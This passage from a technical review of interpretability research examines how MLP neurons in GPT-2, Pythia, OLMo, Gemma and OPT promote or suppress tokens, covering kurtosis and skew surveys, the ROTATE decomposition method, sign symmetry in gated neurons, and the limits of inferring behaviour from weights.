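In the first half of GPT-2 medium, few neurons have high kurtosis. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle onwards, and at the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. This pattern is nearly the same in all five copies of the model, so it isn't an accident of one training run. The copies share an architecture, a training set and a vocabulary, so the pattern could still come from the data or from how the tokeniser splits text. Those explanations are less likely because the pattern was largely the same in the five Pythia models, which have 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, different training text and a different vocabulary.

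Geva, Caciularu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues revise this to say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts. They suggest that a model first assembles candidates for the next token, then sharpens or recalibrates the result in its last layers.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to four models from the GPT-2 family, four Pythia models and three of Microsoft's Phi models. Prediction neurons again appeared around the midpoint. They were most common about 85% of the way through and then declined, while suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, between three and eight times the densities in the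 other two families. Lad and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Part of the difference may come from counting neurons above a cutoff, since a modest rise in kurtosis across all neurons can put many more of them above it.

They also used the logit lens to measure how far each layer's provisional prediction was from the model's final one. The gap began to close quickly at about the depth where prediction neurons became common, and it closed more slowly in Phi-1, which has fewer of them than the other Phi models. This fits the idea that prediction neurons close much of the gap, but the two measurements aren't independent. The logit lens works well when a layer's state lines up with the token directions, and a layer full of prediction neurons adds vectors that line up with them.

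### Sharpening or flattening

Past about 90% of a model's depth, prediction neurons become rarer, but the provisional prediction keeps approaching the final one, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues suspect that suppression neurons are responsible. They suggest that these neurons might remove features that earlier layers built and later layers no longer need, lower the probability of tokens that can't come next, or adjust how confident the model is.

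These accounts can predict opposite effects on the output. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the logits of the second and third tokens by 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.71, which sharpens the prediction. Lowering the first token's logit by 0.5 reduces its probability to 0.48, which flattens the prediction. A neuron that does either one counts as a suppression neuron. In some of the Pythia models, the provisional predictions became less certain in the last layers, which suggests flattening, but that measurement covers the whole layer and doesn't isolate the suppression neurons. The paper's main experiments don't isolate them either, because they delete or swap entire layers. Choosing between the accounts would require knowing which token is most probable when a given suppression neuron fires.

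It is also hard to infer an effect from one neuron's weights because GPT-2 medium has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. For example, some neurons promote years and others suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues propose that these neurons form an ensemble, in which each neuron gives a slightly unreliable estimate of whether a year comes next and the sum is more accurate than any single estimate. If so, the sign of one neuron's cosine with "1970" is a poor guide to what its layer does to that token.

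Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea on the suffix "ing" in GPT-2 XL. They chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons with large effects on it, recorded their activations just before the last token of a text, and trained linear probes to predict whether that token would be "ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons, but probes that used several neurons were more accurate, and sometimes beat the accuracy of the model's own top guess. This shows that information about the suffix is spread over many neurons. It's weak evidence that they work as an ensemble, though, because giving a probe more inputs usually improves it, and predicting whether the next token is "ing" is easier than picking a token from the whole vocabulary.

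### Why a short list of tokens can mislead

A survey uses every number in a vocabulary projection. People who want to know what a particular neuron does usually read only the top 30 or so tokens, which works badly for polysemantic neurons.

Suppose a neuron's output weights are the sum of two vectors, one that favours words about horses and one that favours words about law courts. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 40 horse tokens each score 3, the 40 court tokens each score 2, and the other scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.7. We'd expect fewer than one unrelated token to score above 3, so the top 30 tokens would be almost all horse words, and it would be natural to call this a horse neuron. About 107 unrelated tokens would score above 2, so the court words would start at around rank 150. Yet whenever the neuron fires, it changes the court words' logits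 by two-thirds as much as the horse words'.

A list like this at least looks coherent. When more concepts have similar strength, the top of the list mixes them, and none is obvious. This may be one reason the annotators in the 2022 study by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues saw no concept behind most of the top tokens in GPT-2.

The summary statistics have a related limitation. A hypothetical neuron with ten tokens at 1, ten at −1 and the remaining 980 split evenly between 0.1 and −0.1 has a kurtosis of 22.6 but a skew of zero. The sign of the skew therefore can't classify this neuron, even though it strongly promotes one set of tokens and strongly suppresses another.

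### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to recover the separate concepts from a neuron's weights. Their method, ROTATE, is based on the idea that a vector for a single concept should have a vocabulary projection with high kurtosis, because it singles out a few related tokens. Mixing several such vectors usually lowers the kurtosis, so ROTATE looks for vectors similar to the neuron's weights whose projections have higher kurtosis.

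Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether neurons tied to a single concept have high kurtosis. They used neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues (2025) had identified as having coherent vocabulary projections. Hong and colleagues had shown that disabling these neurons makes the model worse at producing facts about the matching concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. Some of this gap is expected because these neurons already stood out for their projections. Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis during OLMo-2-7B's training. The median started near that of a bell curve, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers. Training therefore produces the high kurtosis, but this doesn't show that the tokens behind it always form a concept.

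The method takes a weight vector $w$ and searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z$ is the vocabulary projection of $v$, and $\text{Kurt}$ is the kurtosis minus 3, so that a bell curve gives zero. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest is a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Without the penalty, the search could settle on some high-kurtosis direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. At $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the values the researchers tried, a rise in $\text{Kurt}$ from 1 to 20 just makes up for a fall in the cosine from 1 to 0.3. A vector can therefore end up more than 70 degrees from the weights it came from and still count as a good solution.

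The search adjusts a reflection, hence the "rotation" in the name. A reflection can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so this amounts to searching over all vectors with $w$'s length.

Each search produces one vector, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search from another random start mostly found the same channel again. So after each search, the researchers mask the tokens whose scores in that channel lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the average, and leave them out of the kurtosis in later searches. The next search then tends to find a channel for a different concept. The researchers run 50 rounds per weight vector. They also tried subtracting each channel from the weights instead of masking tokens, but this recovered less of the original vector.

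Before the first round, ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens", rare tokens with unusual directions, because the search often converged on them without this step. In simpler surveys too, a neuron can have high kurtosis because of a few of these badly trained tokens rather than a concept, so models with more of them might appear to have more prediction and suppression neurons.

The procedure finds similar channels from different random starts, which suggests that it isn't arbitrary. In a test on 50 neurons with four random starts, paired channels from different runs had an average cosine of 0.9. The 50 channels together also reproduce the original weights with a cosine above 0.95, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty keeps some of the original vector in every channel.

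### Tests on input weights

Avrahamy and colleagues ran most of their tests on gate weights, which help determine when a neuron fires, not on output weights. They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The search for channels uses no text, but a language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that activate it.

To measure what they call faithfulness, the researchers had a language model write 40 examples that fit a channel's description and 40 that don't. They ran these through the model under study and recorded the neuron's highest activation on each. A channel passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. To measure completeness, they took texts that strongly activate a neuron, found the channel that best matched each text, and asked a language model to pick that channel's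 description out of five. The other four descriptions came from unrelated neurons, so random guessing would score 0.20.

The comparison methods used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary directions most similar to each neuron's weights served as channels.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
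|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness: better autoencoder method | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness: better autoencoder method | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Across the layers, faithfulness ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 for ROTATE and from 0.33 to 0.49 for the two autoencoder methods. ROTATE's advantage was consistent, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the autoencoders learned to describe states rather than weights. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels still failed the test.

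In a smaller comparison, the researchers treated the top 50 tokens of each neuron's raw projection as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on, and ran the same tests on 20 Gemma neurons. Faithfulness was 0.10 and completeness was 0.04. A score that far below chance is odd, and perhaps the descriptions of these mixed lists were so vague that almost any alternative looked better. The exact figures don't mean much with so few neurons, but they give no support to the idea that reading further down the list is enough to separate a neuron's concepts.

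The researchers also removed single channels from the gate weights. For each text, they identified the channel with the largest dot product with the residual stream. Removing that channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on that text but left it nearly unchanged on texts matched to other channels. They chose each channel for its large dot product, so some drop on the matching texts was to be expected. The small effect on the other texts is more informative, since it means that different channels account for the neuron's firing on different texts.

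### Tests on output weights

A neuron adds a multiple of the same output weight vector whatever made it fire, so all of its output channels act at once. If the vector combines directions for horse words and court words, a text about horses that activates the neuron also changes the logits of court words.

To test output channels, Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique for getting a model to put one of its internal vectors into words. They gave the model a prompt with a few examples of a word followed by itself. In place of the final word, they inserted the neuron's output weights at the first layer, multiplied by 400 because output weights are much shorter than token embeddings. They then counted how many of the few tokens the model generated were among a channel's top 50. For one Gemma neuron, about 18% of the generated tokens matched a channel with top tokens such as "wasn't"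 and "didn't", compared with about 2% after the researchers removed that channel from the output weights.

In both models, removing a channel reduced the share of its own tokens by 87% to 90% on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased that share by 14% to 24%, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel must have changed the share of another's tokens considerably in many cases.

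The large drops show that the model can recover the channel's concept from the output weights, and that this ability depends mostly on the part ROTATE identified. They don't show that the neuron promotes those tokens in ordinary text, where it adds a much smaller multiple of the vector at a later layer, such as layer 18, to a residual stream that already contains much other information. The test instead feeds the vector into the first layer as if it were a word, and it passes through the entire model.

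The channels' tokens also needn't be the ones the neuron directly affects most. For 20 gate vectors from Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's raw vocabulary projection. Of these tokens, 97.1% were outside the raw top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They correctly present this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that a raw projection would never reveal. But randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle, and so could a mixture of tokens from the two ends of the list.

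If output weights behave in the same way, a neuron may not promote a token that ranks high in one of its channels. Suppose a neuron's output weights are the sum of two channels, and a token's dot product is 2 with one and −2 with the other. The token may be among the first channel's top tokens, but its dot product with the output weights is zero, so the neuron has no direct effect on its logit. ROTATE's channels can accurately describe what a weight vector is made of, but the direct effect on a token depends on the whole vector.

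According to the paper's appendix on limitations, ROTATE can only find structure that lines up with the vocabulary. It misses neurons that act in other ways, for example by regulating confidence or tracking position in the text. The evaluation also mainly covered two layers in each of two models.

### What the weights leave open

A survey of weights includes every neuron, so it can support negative claims, for example that few neurons in the first half of GPT-2 medium single out a small set of tokens. Such claims are harder to establish from recorded activations, because a neuron that is inactive on one collection of texts might activate on another.

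The proportions are similar across seeds, however, while most individual neurons are not. Gurnee and colleagues searched one GPT-2 medium for neurons with a close counterpart in the other four, meaning one that fired on the same tokens across 100 million tokens of text. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met their threshold. In the later layers, almost all of these were prediction, suppression or partition neurons, so the labels do describe kinds of neurons that training produces repeatedly. For most neurons, though, a finding about one trained model doesn't carry over to a specific neuron in another.

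In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, whose neurons aren't gated, strong activations are always positive, so a suppression neuron lowers the logits of its tokens. In a gated model, flipping the signs of a neuron's linear input weights and output weights leaves its behaviour and kurtosis unchanged but reverses its skew, so a prediction neuron is relabelled a suppression neuron. Gerstner and Schütze used both labels when choosing neurons for case studies in OLMo-7B, a gated model, and mostly picked those with the highest kurtosis. Picking by kurtosis is a sound way to find neurons that single out a few tokens, and in OLMo these tend to lie in the last layers. But whether such a neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens depends on the sign of its activation.

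Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which Avrahamy and colleagues examine in detail, has both positive and negative activations. One of its output channels has a negative skew, with "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't" at the negative end, so from the weights alone it appears to suppress those words. On a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", the neuron's activation was −4.53, and the negative sign reversed the effect, so the channel promoted them. On code with comparison operators, the activation was 2.76, and the neuron promoted words such as "negative" and "positive" through a different channel.

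Even a neuron that never fires has a vocabulary projection, and the kurtosis of that projection could be as high as any other neuron's. The gap between weights and behaviour is especially clear in looped models, which pass the text through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts prediction and suppression neurons in several of these models. Some of Ouro's are in the repeated block, but in the other models most are in the final layers, which run only once. The paper treats these counts as secondary because a neuron in the repeated block has the same label on every pass, even if its activation is large on one pass and close to zero on the next.

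## When neurons fire, and with which sign

In any language model, a neuron's activation $a$ changes from one token to the next while its output weights $w$ stay the same. Its direct effect on a token's logit, $a\,(w \cdot t)/s$, is positive when $a$ and $w \cdot t$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. The cosine gives only the sign of $w \cdot t$, so finding the sign of the effect also requires the sign of the activation.

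### What values an activation can take

How much we know in advance about the activation's sign depends on the activation function. The table gives activations for four inputs. The input is $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b_{\text{in}}$ for ReLU and GELU, and the gate term for SwiGLU. The last two columns show SwiGLU with different linear terms.

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SwiGLU, linear term 4 | SwiGLU, linear term −4 |
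|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 2.92 | −2.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 11.43 | −11.43 |

A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so whenever it fires, its direct effect on a token's logit has the same sign as its cosine with that token. This is nearly true of GELU neurons too, because their negative activations are always small. At an activation of 3, a GELU neuron adds about 18 times as much of its output weights as it can ever subtract.

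A gated neuron's activation can be as large when negative as when positive. When its gate term is positive, its activation has the same sign as the linear term and can be very large. When its gate term is negative, its activation has the opposite sign to the linear term and is much smaller, because Swish never falls below about −0.28.

Even the small negative values can matter. Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied models with smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish. Disabling only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small group of neurons, which they call Wasserstein neurons, mainly damaged the models' grammar. Disabling a control group harmed overall text prediction equally but caused more damage on tests unrelated to grammar, so the grammar damage wasn't just a general loss of quality. The damage was small in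 each layer but accumulated across layers. Treating a GELU neuron as if it were a ReLU neuron is therefore reasonable for one strong activation, but riskier for the combined effect of many neurons.

### Why the sign of a gated neuron's angle is arbitrary

A gated neuron adds $\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. If we replace $w_{\text{in}}$ by $-w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ by $-w_{\text{out}}$, it adds

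$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

This holds for every $x$, so the model's output is the same on every text. But replacing $w_{\text{out}}$ with $-w_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of the neuron's cosine with every token direction.

Suppose a neuron's gate weights are $(1, 0)$, its linear input weights $(0, 1)$ and its output weights $(1, 2)$, and a token has direction $(-2, -1)$. The cosine between the output weights and the token direction is −0.8. On the input $x = (1, -1)$, the gate term is 1, which Swish turns into 0.731, and the linear term is −1. The activation is the product of the two, −0.731, so the neuron adds $(-0.731, -1.462)$. The dot product of this vector with the token direction is 2.92, so the neuron raises the token's logit even though the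 cosine is negative.

After the flip, the linear input weights are $(0, -1)$ and the output weights are $(-1, -2)$. The activation is now 0.731, the neuron still adds $(-0.731, -1.462)$, and the cosine is 0.8.

The same trick doesn't work for a ReLU neuron, because reversing its input weights changes an input of 2 to −2 and the activation from 2 to 0. We also can't flip the gate weights of a gated neuron, because in the example this would change 0.731 to Swish(−1), which is −0.269.

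The flip is a special case of rescaling a gated neuron's linear input weights and output weights, with a factor of −1. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that this rescaling leaves a SwiGLU neuron's function exactly unchanged when the gate stays fixed. It also finds that models with rescaled weights can train quite differently, although each of its SwiGLU experiments used a single random seed.

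Multiplying by −1 is different because training favours neither version. If $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both change sign, so do their gradients, and a standard optimiser such as Adam then makes the same updates with opposite signs. Initial weights normally come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so the two versions are equally likely at the start. Over many training runs, a given gated neuron should therefore end up pointing towards " again" as often as away from it.

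We should therefore expect about as many positive skews as negative ones among a gated model's high-kurtosis neurons, whatever the neurons do. Labeling the positive ones as prediction neurons and the negative ones as suppression neurons would be about as informative as labeling them at random.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) partly correct for this in OLMo-7B by multiplying the skew by the cosine between the neuron's gate weights and its linear input weights. The flip reverses the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. They reason that if these two sets of weights point in similar directions, the gate and linear terms will usually have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. With this correction and a very high cutoff for kurtosis, they count 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons among the model's 352,256 neurons.

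Gerstner and Schütze call this guess at the activation's sign "not very trustworthy", and a simple calculation supports them. If $x$ were equally likely to point in any direction, the gate and linear terms would have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their weight vectors in radians. A cosine of 0.7 gives a probability of about 25%. A cosine of zero gives 50%, which makes the guess no better than chance. Most neurons in all twelve models they examined have a cosine near zero. Real inputs also aren't spread evenly in all directions, so the guess can fail even when the cosine is large.

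### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Most of the 2025 paper is about the angles between a neuron's own weight vectors, not their angles with token directions. For every neuron in the twelve models, Gerstner and Schütze calculate three cosines: linear input with output, gate with output, and gate with linear input. The angle between output weights and a token direction helps determine which logits the neuron changes, while the angle between input and output weights helps determine whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the direction it responds to. Two neurons can have the same cosine with " again" even if one promotes the word when the residual stream already points in its direction and the other promotes it when the stream doesn't.

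The sign flip doesn't affect the cosine between the linear input weights and the output weights, because it reverses both vectors. The other two cosines change sign, so their signs aren't meaningful on their own. The paper therefore uses their absolute values when it summarises them for each layer.

To see why the surviving sign is meaningful, take the dot product of $w_{\text{in}}$ with the vector that the neuron adds:

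$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}})$$

This is the change along the direction that the linear input weights read, apart from the scale of the normalisation. When the gate term and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ are both positive, the change has the same sign as $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, so the neuron pushes the state further in the direction it already pointed along $w_{\text{in}}$. If $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ is negative instead, the change has the opposite sign and the neuron pushes the state back.

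A negative gate term reverses the sign of the change. Suppose $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ is −0.4 and the linear term is 2. At a gate term of 2, the change is −1.41, which weakens the direction, while at a gate term of −1 it is 0.22, which strengthens it.

Gerstner and Schütze use the cosines to sort neurons into six classes. In the table, "aligned" means the cosine is far from zero, whether positive or negative. A cutoff of about 0.5 fits the examples in the paper. The counts are for OLMo-7B and include neurons the paper lists as atypical members of a class.

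| Class | Linear input and output weights | Gate and output weights | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Not aligned | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Not aligned | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Not aligned | Aligned | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Not aligned | Not aligned | 192,377 |

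In the conditional classes, the gate responds to something other than the direction the neuron writes. A conditional enrichment neuron therefore strengthens a direction only when another condition also holds. In a proportional change neuron, the gate responds to the direction the neuron writes. The linear term responds to something else and determines how much of that direction the neuron adds or subtracts.

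Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all twelve models. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 belong to a class other than orthogonal output, compared with a quarter in the whole model. Of that half, more than 80% are conditional enrichment neurons. The median cosine between linear input and output weights peaks in the same layers, then falls below zero towards the end of the model. So most neurons in the late layers have output weights that point at least slightly against their linear input weights.

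Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the enrichment neurons help the model recall facts by adding concepts related to those it has already detected, such as Dublin when the text is about Ireland. The late depletion neurons might remove information that the model no longer needs to predict the next token. Both ideas fit the depth pattern, but Gerstner and Schütze don't test either by disabling neurons, which they list as future work.

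The pattern also doesn't hold in older models. In GPT-2, which isn't gated, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the early layers, so a rule of thumb about depth from one architecture could be backwards in another.

Two weight vectors with a cosine near zero can still respond to the same concept. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. If $(1, 1)$ is the direction for some concept, a neuron with these gate and linear input weights checks for the concept in two ways, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. When both weight vectors are $(1, 0)$, the gate and linear terms always have the same sign, so the activation is never negative. It can be large on the half of the plane where the input's first entry is positive, and it stays below 0.5 on the other half. When the weight vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0,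 1)$, a large positive activation requires both entries of the input to be positive, which is true on only a quarter of the plane. This might explain why conditional neurons are much more common than unconditional ones.

### Six neurons in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in detail. They chose neurons that single out a few tokens, ran the model on 20 million tokens of its training data, and looked at the texts where each neuron had its largest positive and negative activations. In the table, the number before the dot is the layer, counting from 0 to 31.

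| Neuron | Class | Main token | Output weights point | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | Enrichment | "review" | Towards it | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | Conditional enrichment | "well" | Towards it | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | Conditional depletion | "these" | Towards it | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 29.4180 | Orthogonal output | "there" | Towards it | 14.41 | −2.31 |
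| 30.10972 | Proportional change | "when" | Away from it | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 31.9634 | Depletion | "again" | Away from it | 5.12 | −3.48 |

Although gated neurons can activate strongly with either sign, most of these activate much more strongly with one sign than the other. In the first four rows, the largest positive activation is five or six times the size of the largest negative one. For these neurons, we could interpret the output weights roughly correctly by assuming that activations are always positive. That assumption would mislead us about neuron 30.10972. Its output weights point away from "when", but its strongest activations are negative, so they promote the word.

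That neuron's gate term is positive when the residual stream doesn't already favour "when", and its linear term is negative when the stream contains words about time, such as "timing" or "dates". If both conditions hold, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". If the stream contains neither "when" nor anything about time, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

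The neuron's largest negative activation is on "at" in "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the text continues with "as soon as". This is odd because the neuron promotes "when" there, and "at when" isn't English. Gerstner and Schütze noticed that many of the neuron's strongest activations are on "at" where the natural next word is "once". They suspect that the training data includes machine-made paraphrases that replaced "once" with a synonym, and they found one page that contains "at when". If they are right, the neuron learned to promote "when" where people would never use it, which no one could guess from the output weights alone.

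The neuron for "again" is harder to interpret. Its output and gate weights point away from " again", while its linear input weights point towards it. Its strong positive activations are often on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". There it lowers the logit of " again", perhaps to keep the model from predicting a somewhat similar adverb. Its strong negative activations have no obvious connection with the word. The largest is on "door" in a sentence that continues with "often". Gerstner and Schütze speculate that the residual stream sometimes points away from " again" by accident, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and that the neuron corrects for this.

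The neuron also has weaker negative activations on words such as "once", where "again" would be a natural continuation. In these texts, the residual stream already points slightly towards " again", which makes the gate term slightly negative and the linear term positive. The activation is therefore negative, and this depletion neuron strengthens the direction it usually weakens, as the formula predicts for a negative gate term.

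*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) returns to this neuron with a tool that sorts a gated neuron's activations by the signs of both terms. It reports that the output weights point towards " again" and that the gate and linear input weights both point away from it. This differs from the 2025 description by exactly the sign flip, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The linear input weights and output weights have both reversed, and the gate weights haven't. The 2026 paper preprocesses the weights before describing them, which would explain the change. A reader who looked only at the angle and ignored the activation would call the neuron a suppressor of " again" from the 2025 description and a booster from the 2026 one.

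With the 2026 signs, the cosine between the gate weights and the linear input weights is 0.72, so the researchers expected the gate and linear terms to usually have the same sign. If the inputs were evenly spread, the terms would have opposite signs about 25% of the time. But on 67.7% of tokens, the gate term was positive and the linear term was negative, so the neuron lowered the logit of " again". The neuron's repaired skew label from the 2025 paper is "prediction neuron", which is wrong for most tokens.

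Both terms were negative on 17.34% of tokens. The strongest activations in this group occur where "again" is the correct or a plausible next word. A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed them, because activations are larger when the gate term is positive. The tool used here shows only the 16 strongest examples of each kind, so it's unclear how many weaker activations are related to "again".

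The neuron is in the last layer, so we can be confident about the sign of its direct effect on the logit in each case. We are less certain how much it affects the model's predictions, since neither paper reports what happens to the probability of "again" without the neuron. The six neurons also aren't typical. Gerstner and Schütze picked ones they expected to be interpretable, all six are in the last four layers, and two are from the enrichment and depletion classes, which together make up about 0.3% of the model's neurons.

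### Suppression neurons that fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons in GPT-2 medium, which lower the logits of a set of tokens, fire far more often when the next token does belong to that set. We might have expected a neuron that suppresses years, for example, to fire when a year would be a mistake.

This makes it easy to misread a neuron from its activating examples. Suppose that a neuron lowers the logits of years whenever it fires, and that it fires on 30% of the positions before a year and 1% of all other positions. If years make up 2% of tokens, then in 10,000 positions it fires 60 times before a year and 98 times elsewhere. A year follows 38% of the times it fires, which is 19 times the base rate. Someone who read the texts where it fires, many of them ending just before a year, would reasonably conclude that it predicts years.

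Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. A neuron like this could improve predictions even if it usually fires before a year. Suppose the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 0.9 in some type of context, but a year actually comes next only 70% of the time. The model's average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct outcome, here year or no year) is

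$$-0.7 \ln 0.9 - 0.3 \ln 0.1 = 0.765$$

If a suppression neuron lowers the logit of every year by 1.35, the total probability of years falls to 0.7 and the average loss falls to 0.611. The neuron increases the loss in the 70% of these contexts where a year does come next. This is outweighed by the drop in loss in the other 30%, where the model would otherwise have confidently predicted a year.

This would also help decide between two accounts of suppression neurons in late layers. They might sharpen predictions by removing unlikely tokens, or flatten them by lowering the probabilities of the most likely ones. If they mainly fire when the tokens they suppress are likely, flattening seems the better description, at least for these neurons.

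There is still little evidence for hedging. Gurnee and colleagues present it as an intuition, and a suppression neuron might fire before years only because it responds to the same clues as the neurons that promote them. A better test would compare positions where the rest of the model gives years the same probability. If the hedging explanation is right, years should appear in the text less often at the positions where the suppression neuron fires.

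### Neurons that write against the current token

A neuron can also write in the direction opposite to the token the model has just read, which is easy to confuse with suppressing a possible next token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied this in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so its neurons' activations are never negative.

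Token detectors are neurons that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. The search for them covered the first half of each model. A neuron qualified if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title".

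More than 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that trigger them. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model fires on forms of "weather". Its output weights score highest with " patterns" and " conditions", which often follow "weather", and among the lowest with " weather" itself. A similar neuron for "title" promotes "holder". Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token from the residual stream as it predicts the next one. Researchers had assumed that later additions only obscured the current token.

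If the signs were random, only about half of the neurons would point away from their triggers, not 80%. But these neurons are in the first half of the model, where comparisons with token directions are less reliable. OPT also uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its token directions, so the angle can't show whether a neuron erases the word the model has just read or makes the model less likely to repeat it. Many later layers act on the result, so the neuron could have either effect, or both.

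The texts that activate such a neuron all end in "weather", but its output weights point away from " weather", so it would be wrong to conclude from the texts that it promotes that token. Its effect on the next token is better described as promoting words like "patterns". Calling it a suppressor of "weather" would suggest that it fires when "weather" might come next, but it fires just after the word has appeared.

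Voita and colleagues also found many neurons that never fired once across more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were like this, so most of the vocabulary projections there belong to neurons that had no effect on those texts.

How often a neuron fires is related to the angle between its input and output weights. In two GPT-2 models and a small Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that fire very frequently have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. They report this as a mystery. Gerstner and Schütze found a similar correlation in OLMo-7B, where neurons with more strongly opposed linear input and output weights have positive gate terms more often. Both results come from comparing a neuron's weight vectors with each other, not with a token direction.

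### Similar directions at different times

Two neurons can have similar output weights and still serve different functions if they fire on different texts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes an example among the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. He recorded their activations on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and picked out seven that fire on 79% to 91% of tokens. He calls these consensus neurons because they tend to fire together when the text is predictable. Neuron 2123 has high activations on only 11.3% of tokens, mainly where the text is hard to predict, such as in the middle of a rare word.

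The output weights of neuron 2123 have a cosine of 0.838 with the average output direction of the seven consensus neurons. Both favour common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. But neuron 2123 fires less often as more consensus neurons fire. Its firing rate is 94 percentage points lower on tokens where all seven fire than on tokens where none do. From the output weights alone, we'd probably treat these neurons as near duplicates.

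The similarity is partly a result of how Balogh chose the neurons. One of his criteria for a consensus neuron was that its output weights point in roughly the same direction as the layer's average output on predictable text. The timing also depends on what counts as firing. Neuron 2123's activation is above 1 on 11.3% of tokens, but its absolute value is above 0.1 on 70.9%, which is much closer to the rates for the consensus neurons. Balogh uses the lower threshold for most neurons, so a neuron can count as firing when its activation is slightly negative and it is subtracting its output weights. For example, GELU turns an input of −0.75 into about −0.17. Balogh reports that his main results hold for thresholds from 0.01 to 1.

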